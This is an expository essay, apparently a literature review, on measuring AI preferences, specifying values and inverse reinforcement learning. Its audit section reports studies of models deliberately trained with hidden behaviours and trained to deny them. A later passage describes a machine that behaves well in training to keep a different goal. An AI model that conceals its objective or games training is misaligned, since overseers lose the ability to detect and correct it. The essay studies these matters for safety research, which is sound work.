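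Their method treats the utility of each outcome as a random number that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If two outcomes' averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time.

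Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

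Predicting more choices of the same kind is an easy test of fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to predict a different kind of behaviour. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the results without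 knowing which outcome had been offered.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work. The pleas for effort show that the models had not been doing their best, which counts against the explanation that they worked hard either way because many of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives. Zhou and Ackerman also report that offering a preferred outcome led to no better work than offering nothing. The models may still have cared about the outcomes but not believed in the sponsor.

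In other situations, a model's preferences seem to predict what it does. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study in which preferences matched the advice models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models shared several preferences, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. An observer could use these results to predict which task a model will pick, but not how hard it will work on that task.

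Researchers also dispute whether a single utility function is the right description of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a rule that must hold if a model has one ranking and all its inconsistencies come from the same kind of random noise. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule significantly on every set of choices.

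This counts against a single ranking with uniform noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A is always worth 2, B is always worth 1, and C is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Under their formula, the model chooses A over B every time and B over C 69% of the time, but A over C only 84% of the time. A model with a single utility function can therefore break the rule if it is much less certain about some outcomes than others.

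*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) proposes a more direct check: systematically varying the details of a choice to see whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

Training text could explain some of the consistency in these experiments. Larger models have utilities more similar to one another's, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. A model might answer questions about parrots and lives consistently because its training text contains stable attitudes, even if those attitudes have little effect on what it does elsewhere.

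Asking a model what it prefers is an unreliable way to predict what it will choose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and the ones their choices reveal.

### Finding a hidden objective

An observer has a harder task if a model conceals that its internal objective differs from its stated one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behaving well may be useful to a system whatever its objective is. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about such a model's objective.

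Researchers study this problem by deliberately giving a model a secret and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. It also describes a 2025 exercise in which investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

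Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems.

Sheshadri and colleagues taught the models these behaviours with either sample conversations or made-up reports that described the model as behaving that way. At first, the models often confessed when asked directly, so they evidently had some knowledge of their own behaviour. The researchers then trained them not to confess, in one of two ways.

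The investigator could question a model at length before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. The models that were hardest to investigate had been trained on sample conversations and explicitly penalised for confessing. The investigator succeeded on these models only 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools.

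In some of the successes, the investigator found a clue and then tested it. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

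Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped in some cases. By chatting with one version, the investigator discovered its scepticism about regulating AI in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that picks out the concepts active inside the model, it succeeded in 8. But another tool, intended to make models more honest, led them to claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. Even with good evidence, it sometimes failed to think of the right explanation. For example, it saw that concepts about programming contests were active in a model that cheated on programming problems, but asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

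Tools that look inside the model were more useful in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where models hid specific facts, such as the user's gender or a secret word. When an auditor asked directly, these tools consistently helped in every setting except the secret word, where almost nothing worked. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it was also very successful in the other settings. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains models to own up. It questions each model ten times and records how many details of its hidden objective the model reveals and whether it offers a false one.

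In these audits, the tool that had models continue fragments of text worked best on models trained on made-up reports, succeeding more than 80% of the time. Those models may have been reproducing parts of the reports, which would reveal the answer without the investigator having to infer it from their choices. A real model with a harmful objective might not have been trained on a description of that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge unintentionally.

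The investigator also only had to describe a hidden behaviour, not predict what the model would do in a new situation. The difference is small for a simple habit, since an observer who finds that a model flatters people can expect more flattery. An observer who finds that a model favours Russia's interests could predict its behaviour in situations the audit never covered, but would first have to work out what the model believes would serve those interests.

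## Can values be specified by telling a machine to do what a well-meaning agent would do?

Suppose a program D takes a utility function U and a description of a situation, and returns the action that an agent maximising U would take there. The proposal is to build a machine that always takes the action D returns for a good U. The machine would work out what a well-meaning agent would do and then do it, without needing good intentions of its own.

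D works equally well for any utility function. Given one that counts paperclips, it returns the action of a paperclip maximiser. D does not determine which utility function is good, so someone still has to supply U, which is the task of value specification. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) describes a solution to this task as a function that gives the value of any outcome, which someone could then attach to a general-purpose maximiser.

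The machine's designers could try to write this function out. They could also describe it in ordinary language, or point to an existing agent and tell D to use whatever that agent values.

### What the agent would do, and what would serve its goal

Even with a good U, the instruction could mean predicting what the agent would do or advising it on what to do. A doctor who wants patients to recover but hasn't heard of a new and better drug will prescribe the old one. A machine that does what the doctor would do will also prescribe the old drug, because it acts only on what the doctor knows.

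Designers would therefore probably want D to answer the advice question, using the most accurate beliefs available. But D might then return an action the doctor would never have considered and might not approve of. The designers could no longer test D by comparing its answers with what the doctor does.

The machine and the agent also have different abilities and needs. A kind person who can't perform surgery will leave it to someone else, but a machine that is better at surgery than any surgeon perhaps shouldn't. A kind person also stops to eat, which the machine doesn't need to do. The instruction makes more sense if the machine does what the agent would do with the machine's abilities, or what the agent would want the machine to do. Both versions concern a situation the agent has never been in, so D has less evidence.

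### When a prediction becomes an action

D by itself only answers questions. Once a machine carries out its answers, the two together have the same policy as the agent D describes:

machine's action in situation s = D(U, s) = a U-maximiser's action in situation s

An observer could not distinguish this machine from a U-maximiser by its actions alone. Similarly, Armstrong's oracle and human-level AI together act like a single agent with the AI's goal.

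A function that is right in nearly every case can also be useless for a maximiser, because its errors can determine what the maximiser does. Suppose the designers' function gives the right score to 999 of 1,000 possible plans, but gives the highest score to one terrible plan. Someone who picked a plan at random would choose the terrible one about once in a thousand tries, but D will return it every time because it looks for the highest score.

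Suppose that U is perfect but D mispredicts one action in 10,000. If a person reads each answer before acting, some of these mistakes will do no harm. A machine that takes 100,000 actions a day without a person checking them will make about ten mistakes a day. Having a person check each action would help with mistakes that a person can recognise, but would slow the machine to the speed of a person.

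### Writing the function out

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommend looking to "ideal preference" theories, which hold that what is good depends on what people would want under better conditions, such as knowing more. A machine's values would then be specified by referring to people rather than by writing out a utility function.

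Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty by imagining that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. You could add that she must be alive and not badly burned, but you would also have to mention many other things you care about. In the passage Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says that a finite message could describe all the judgements you would make, but that it need not be short.

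In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few buckets, the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket would raise this to 99.9%, a tiny gain of 0.009 in expected utility. The broom keeps pouring because a wet floor doesn't reduce its utility.

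Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later explained that such examples show how hard it is to find a ranking of outcomes that a machine can maximise to complete even a small task without serious side effects. He said they were never about machines misunderstanding the word "fill".

### Would a clever machine know what was meant?

Some researchers find these stories incoherent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks the idea that a superintelligence told to make people happy might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

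Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard argued that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not teach a network to exclude every microscopic smiley face it could build, and that if they did, the AI would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces instead.

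Loosemore proposes "checking code", which compares the machine's goal with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first.

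Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different rules in mind. Loosemore is right if the machine must take no action until the programmers approve it, because rewiring their brains is itself an action that needs approval. But if the machine's goal is to maximise approval, rewiring would produce plenty of it, as Yudkowsky argues. The rule that requires permission looks safer, but the programmers would still have to define what counts as an action, and whether approval counts if the machine got it by describing a plan misleadingly.

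Loosemore's main argument starts from the claim that any intelligent machine will know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If the machine carries on with the dopamine plan even though its programmers protest that the plan is plainly a mistake, it must be treating its conclusion as infallible. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no superintelligence could tolerate the contradiction between the doctrine and its knowledge that it can be wrong.

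Loosemore expects a machine with this flaw to redesign itself to take as much context as possible into account, as human minds do. In the 2014 paper, he concludes that even the worst-designed machine of this kind would make itself safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, says only that the machine would become "(probably) safer".

This argument works for mistakes about how to reach a goal. A machine whose goal is to make useful paperclips, and which plans to make them out of ice, is wrong by its own standard and will change its plan once it learns that ice melts. The argument works less well when the goal itself is wrong. The machine that ranks its plans by the reading on the factory's counter can know that turning the counter by hand makes no paperclips, and that its designers wanted paperclips. It has no false belief to correct, so admitting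 that its reasoning is fallible gives it no reason to stop.

### Knowing and being motivated

In 2013, Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He argued that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did, but that understanding a goal is different from having it. MIRI's research agenda makes the same point with contraception, in a passage Barnett quotes. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

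Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of telling the machine to do what its makers meant. Programmers write the first version of the machine, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. They must write its goal before it is clever enough to work out what they mean, and while their own understanding of human values is incomplete. That incomplete understanding still determines what the machine does, even after the machine understands human values fully.

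The programmers might instead tell the first version to adopt better values once it is intelligent enough to find them, but they would have to define "better values" in code before the machine understood what they meant. Suppose they define better values as those that lead the programmers to press an approval button. When the machine becomes more intelligent, it will understand that having good values is different from getting the button pressed, but its goal will still be defined by the button.

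Bensinger's argument doesn't show that the task is impossible. If programmers found a way to make a machine care about what they really meant, they could leave the rest of the problem to the machine. He claims that finding a way to do this is most of the problem, and that a superintelligence can't help because it doesn't exist yet when the programmers need it.

### What language models changed

The argument about the order of events assumes that programmers write a goal by hand before the machine understands language. Developers of language models instead train a model on a vast amount of human writing first, and then train it further to behave as they want. The model has therefore learned a lot about what people mean before anyone gives it a goal.

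Barnett argues that this weakens part of the older case for pessimism. His claim concerns value specification, which he distinguishes from both understanding human values and caring about them. A machine that merely understands human values might lie when asked about them, or say nothing. To specify values, we need a function we can consult that gives reasonable answers. Barnett does not claim that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger predicted AI would fail to understand human values.

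Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function in 2023. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people intended, even when their words could have meant something else. He expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the problem was completely solved.

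He quotes a 2016 paper as evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard. In it, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the *Fantasia* talk, Soares also distinguished specifying a machine's objective from making the machine pursue it, and discussed difficulties with both.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and said the complexity of human values matters because it makes what has to get into the preferences complex. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be useful if anyone could build the machine, but a lack of good bearings was never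 what prevented people from building it.

Another participant doubted that the distinction is so clear for a language model. If a model predicts what a helpful assistant would reply and gives that prediction as its reply, it has helped. The same applies to D, whose predictions become the machine's policy. But the model only helps if it predicts the right thing. A model that predicts which answer people will rate highly will give false answers whenever people prefer them.

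Bensinger objected that a machine could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good. This takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Other participants found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and can't take in all the machine's information about its situation. A language model inside the machine could have access to all of that information and check every step. The added speed and information seem a real advantage, but they don't give the machine a reason to follow the model's judgement.

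He also argued that good values may be harder to instil than accurate beliefs because reality, in Bensinger's phrase, "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will get surprising results that push it towards the truth, but caring less about human welfare will not make its beliefs about chemistry less accurate.

A reader answered that developers can make training penalise bad behaviour too. If half of the training examples reward the machine for doing the right thing, it will lose as much by behaving badly as by getting its facts wrong. Bensinger replied with an example in which developers want a machine that maximises the number of diamonds, but training produces one that wants to calculate digits of π. If the machine believes that making diamonds will get it more digits, perhaps because it has worked out that its developers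 want diamonds, it will make them throughout its training. It will earn the same rewards as a machine that wants diamonds, so training will not correct its goal.

Most people know to call an ambulance for a woman in labour if their car has a flat tyre. Soares replied to Barnett that answering such questions correctly doesn't identify something a powerful machine could safely maximise. In the example of the function with one bad score in a thousand, a test with a hundred ordinary questions would probably miss the bad plan, but a maximiser would find it.

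Soares thought it was probably right to refer to people's judgement instead of describing what they value. But he would not refer to a language model's representation of a person, because small errors in how it represents people's moral reflection could grow into large differences in what the machine does. He had also long held that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

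### Written specifications

A year later, Barnett restated his claim more simply. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety imagined a machine that would follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so this fear was a poor match for existing systems. One reviewer of the post agreed that it had identified a real change of opinion. The reviewer recalled that in 2007, people in these circles had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a convenient form, and that by 2023 a language model could do it.

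Developers now train models on specifications that describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. A specification is much easier to write than a utility function, because the model can fill in what the specification leaves out. For example, a specification can tell the model to be considerate without listing everything that consideration involves.

However, training a model on a written specification does not guarantee that the model's internal objective will match the stated one. A developer can't rule out a mismatch by reading the specification, and the audits of models with hidden behaviours show that testing the model may not reveal one either.

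Kovařík, the game theorist who studied simulation, took a middle position in the discussion. He thought current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether more powerful ones will do so robustly. They would need to have no concerns that conflict with those preferences, apply the preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when they search much harder for ways to reach their goals. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters for bad requests and answers.

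How accurate a specification must be depends on what the machine does with it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that even minor flaws in motivation could be a problem in some systems, but argues that people should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. For such a system, the most important motivation is to reject harmful ways of carrying out an instruction. If a machine rejects the one terrible plan in a thousand, it doesn't matter much whether it ranks the other 999 perfectly. But it must recognise the terrible plan even if nobody has seen that kind of plan before.

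### "Do what I would have wanted"

Oleg Trott's *Alignment* proposes a goal stated in one sentence of ordinary language. The machine should do whatever some person X would have wanted from it after taking time to think the matter over carefully. Whoever builds the machine would choose X. X is the person as they were before the superintelligence existed, so the machine can't succeed by manipulating them. There is also no reward for it to capture. Trott expects a smarter machine to follow the instruction better because it would interpret the intended meaning more accurately.

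Trott starts with a model that has learned only to predict text, and gives it this goal in its prompt. Several readers replied that such a model would write whatever text is likely to follow the prompt, rather than do what X would have wanted. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", for example, an accurate predictor would write fiction, since a text with that title is almost certainly a story. Asked for plans for a working fusion power plant, it would write something fictional or wrong, because nobody knows how to build one and there are no correct plans to imitate. A better predictor would be more likely to write such text.

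Trott answered that we could also describe people as just clumps of molecules that follow the laws of physics, yet we still speak of their goals. A reader accepted the comparison but thought it failed. If you accurately simulate the molecules of someone picking an apple, the simulation will show a person picking an apple, but an accurate prediction of the text that follows a request for a great discovery will be what people write after such requests, which is seldom a great discovery.

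In the terms used for D, this model answers a prediction question about the wrong agent. It predicts what the author of such a document would write next, but the instruction requires it to work out what X would want. The objection applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Developers can train a model further to carry out instructions, but the result depends on what that training leads the model to pursue.

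Trott's instruction also depends on what X would conclude after careful thought, which may have no single answer. One reader recognised it as a one-person version of "coherent extrapolated volition", an older proposal by Yudkowsky. Another collected objections to that proposal. Which arguments persuade people can depend on the order they hear them in and on their mood. If the machine models X as better informed or more intelligent, it has to choose among many ways of improving a person, and these may lead to different values.

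This is less serious if X would be happy with any of the results. A third participant said that if there are many futures people would love, a machine could pick one at random and do very well. The reply is persuasive when careful thought leads to several good answers, but it doesn't help if one version of X would be horrified by what another would want.

### Predicted commands

A machine could also refer to a person by predicting that person's orders. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this idea in 2015. They used "genie" for an AI that carries out a person's commands one after another. A "pseudo-genie" predicts what the person would say at each point and carries that out without waiting for the command. It also predicts the person's answers to any questions it asks.

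Christiano wanted to show that if an AI works well with a person constantly involved, developers could turn it into one that works well with very little involvement, provided it can predict the person well enough. He was not trying to say what good values are. Yudkowsky (2015) quotes two versions of his claim.

The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also have failed catastrophically. If it predicts every command correctly, it will do what the real genie would have done, even when the person's commands are mistakes. For example, if a factory owner would have ordered something disastrous and a real genie would have obeyed, the pseudo-genie will carry out the same order.

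Yudkowsky agreed with the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and listed some things that might. Suppose the pseudo-genie runs through 99 rounds of questions and answers by itself, and then consults the actual owner. The owner won't remember those rounds, as they would with a real genie, and so may answer the next question differently. The pseudo-genie might also word its questions differently from the real genie, and in particular might find new ways to word them to get a certain response. He added that very detailed simulations of a person might be conscious, and that the claim holds only if we don't count harm to them as a catastrophe.

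His larger doubt was about accuracy. He expected that most genies people would want to build could not make predictions known to be reliable at the most critical moments. He conceded that a genie that could make such predictions would be fairly easy to convert, with far less work than building it had taken.

The strong claim allows some inaccurate predictions. If the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if a prediction seems "obviously and badly wrong" or the real genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky asked who decides what is obviously wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, and the person shouts that red is nothing like white.

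The AI's guess is sensible, even though the person sees it as an obvious blunder. If the AI treats the barrels as draws with unknown odds, a standard rule gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, that the tenth is red. After a thousand red barrels, the same rule would give about 99.9%, so the AI would be even more confident just before its first white one. The contents of the barrels stand for parts of a person's values that earlier answers don't settle. Yudkowsky concluded that a person needs to stay involved in exactly those cases where a good guess could still strike people as badly wrong.

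Small, reasonable errors could also add up. Suppose a person reviews a plan in ten ways and has a 40% chance of spotting a certain flaw each time. The person will most likely miss the flaw on any single check, so a pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely result will predict ten misses and go ahead with the plan. If the checks are independent, the person has only a 0.6% chance of missing the flaw all ten times. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, because people who miss a flaw once tend to miss it again.

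Yudkowsky worried more about a long series of commands. Suppose the person would say something important about once in 100 rounds. Silence is the best guess in every round, but a pseudo-genie that guesses silence 100 times has left out something the person would probably have said. (If the chance is 1% in each round, independently, there is a 63% chance that the person would have spoken up at least once.) Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that by the hundredth round the person would be very likely to speak, so predicting silence would then be a large and obvious error. But things might get worse so gradually, over a million rounds, that no single round contains an obvious error.

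A pseudo-genie could avoid some of this by picking commands at random, in proportion to their predicted probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one. It would then raise the important point about as often as the person would. But it would also sometimes pick an unlikely and harmful command that the person would not have given.

Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano mostly agreed about the weak claim but differed in how well they expected a suitable AI to predict people. He also suspected a deeper disagreement, though he said he might be misdescribing Christiano. He compared building a safe superintelligence to building a space shuttle that one faulty seal could destroy. He thought Christiano felt less strongly that tolerating enough minor flaws automatically leads to disaster.

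### Options nobody has imagined

A person can only give commands about things they have some idea of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that this would make even a perfectly obedient superintelligence hard to instruct. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and describes what the humans might have done.

If the ants had told humans to build bridges and kill anteaters, the humans would have done so and never studied disease, so they could not have helped when an infection struck. If the ants had rewarded humans for killing anteaters, the humans might have bred anteaters on farms and released them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this or even understood it afterwards.

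Safer arrangements give up much of the benefit. Humans who could only answer questions might tell the ants where to find food, but could never explain infection to them. Humans who could only take actions that ants recognise might lead a sick ant away from the colony, but could not use a drug to kill the fungus.

Conitzer's last case resembles the instruction to do what someone would have wanted. Humans set up a council to decide what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Its members disagree about this, and the ants cannot resolve the disagreement. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want in such cases has a meaningful answer.

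The comparison is deliberately extreme, and he suggests that many researchers working on instructing AI may have a less powerful machine in mind. Unlike ants, people can also say in advance how they want a machine to treat matters they don't understand. For example, they could ask it to explain what it can and leave the rest alone. That would rule out the anteater farms, but it might also rule out the drug.

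## Can the utility function be recovered from an existing agent?

To give D a real person's utility function, designers first have to find out what it is. They could watch what the person does and infer a goal that would have produced those actions. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually represent the goal as a reward function, which scores each step the agent takes instead of a whole course of events.

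Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using the method to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example, or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the inferred reward needs to be more accurate for some purposes than for others. A machine that only has to imitate a driver can use any reward that makes it drive the same way, but one that takes its values from a person needs the person's actual goals, because it will pursue them with its own abilities and in situations the person has never faced.

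A reward function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because every policy then has the same expected utility. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for the reward that maximises the margin by which the observed policy beats the alternatives. If someone picks tea over coffee and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives tea 1 and coffee −1. That rules out the zero reward, but the person may only slightly prefer tea, and a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is.

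### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper problem. An observer sees only a person's policy, and has to split it into a reward function and a "planner", their term for whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

Suppose someone offers Ruth an apple or a doughnut, and she takes the doughnut. All of these explanations fit:

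| Ruth's planner | Reward for apple | Reward for doughnut | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 0 | 1 | Doughnut |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | 0 | −1 | Doughnut |
| Ignores reward: always takes the doughnut | 0 | 0 | Doughnut |

A machine that accepts the first explanation will bring Ruth doughnuts, and one that accepts the second will bring her apples. The third explanation gives a machine no reason to bring either. The zeros in the last row could be any other numbers, since this planner doesn't use them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

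Watching Ruth for longer would not help. The argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations can fit everything she would do. Any of the three can therefore be used to predict her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about scientific theories that always give the same predictions. But the designers of D want to keep Ruth's reward and replace her planner with a better one, and the explanations then lead to opposite actions.

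A machine that can't tell which reward is right can do little to limit the loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst it can do is bring a snack worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

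The anti-rational Ruth seems absurd, and scientists normally reject an absurd theory in favour of a simpler one that fits the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not pick out the right explanation here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's whole policy is a million bits long. Running any correct planner on its reward produces that policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a million bits. But some useless explanations are hardly any longer:

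- A planner that contains Ruth's policy and ignores reward, with a reward of zero.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth would do and 0 for anything else.
- The previous explanation with both parts reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and whatever Ruth would do earns −1.

Each takes the policy and adds a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

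The explanation we want is probably longer, because it must also state which of Ruth's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, asking people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds about their own choices. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation we want is longer, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Such a definition would probably solve the problem.

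Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. If Ruth wants to be healthy but is weak-willed, reversing both her reward and her planner takes only a few extra bits and gives the same behaviour. The two explanations need not be equally probable. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and nothing ensures that the shorter one is right.

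Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising explanations that take a long time to run, but versions of the useless ones run almost as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three above, but would still allow a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### When the observer knows how the agent chooses

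Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming a rule that connects reward to behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out what an observer can learn under the standard rules, including perfect optimisation and softmax.

A perfect optimiser reveals little about its utility function. If it always uses the best of three machines, an observer can't tell how it ranks the other two. An agent that follows the softmax rule reveals more, because it sometimes uses the worse machines, and how often it uses them shows how much worse they are. Skalse and Abate prove that this agent's behaviour is enough to determine how it ranks every policy in its present environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, also finds that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and works out what one can learn about agents that randomise in a similar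 way.

Some uncertainty remains even with softmax, and it matters when the environment changes. Suppose machine A always gives an agent a reward of 10, and machine B works half the time. Each row below is a possible reward function.

| Reward if B works | Reward if B fails | Average if B works 50% of the time | 51% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 15 | 15.3 | 27 |
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 14.7 | 3 |
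| −985 | 1,015 | 15 | −5 | −785 |

While B works half the time, all three agents value it at 15 and behave identically. If an engineer repairs B so that it works 90% of the time, the first agent will prefer B and the other two will prefer A. The third will prefer A even if B improves by only one percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new environment's probabilities differ at all from the old ones, two reward functions that fit the data can differ as much as any two reward functions can. The same is true if the agent's discount factor changes.

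The observer could rule out the third row by assuming that people don't have such extreme rewards. That assumption doesn't rule out the second row, which has the same numbers as the first, so the observer would also have to assume that nobody wants machines to break.

Under any of the standard rules, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the environment's probabilities or the agent's discount factor can also infer a reward that is, in the worst case, nearly unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate were surprised that this holds for the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

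Errors about how rational the agent is can be less serious. If the agent follows the softmax rule and the observer is wrong only about β, which measures how reliably the agent picks better options, the observer still infers the correct ranking of policies. An observer who needs only the best policy can still infer it when the agent departs from the softmax rule, as long as, in every situation, the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. These guarantees don't hold for an observer who wrongly assumes that the agent optimises perfectly.

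These theorems describe possible errors rather than typical ones. Skalse and Abate show that tiny errors in observing an agent's policy can reverse the inferred reward, but their proof uses agents that are almost indifferent between their options. They also report 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human choice sometimes produced large errors, but more accurate models produced smaller ones. The observer may get no warning of an error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of the agent can still yield a well-defined reward that is not the agent's own.

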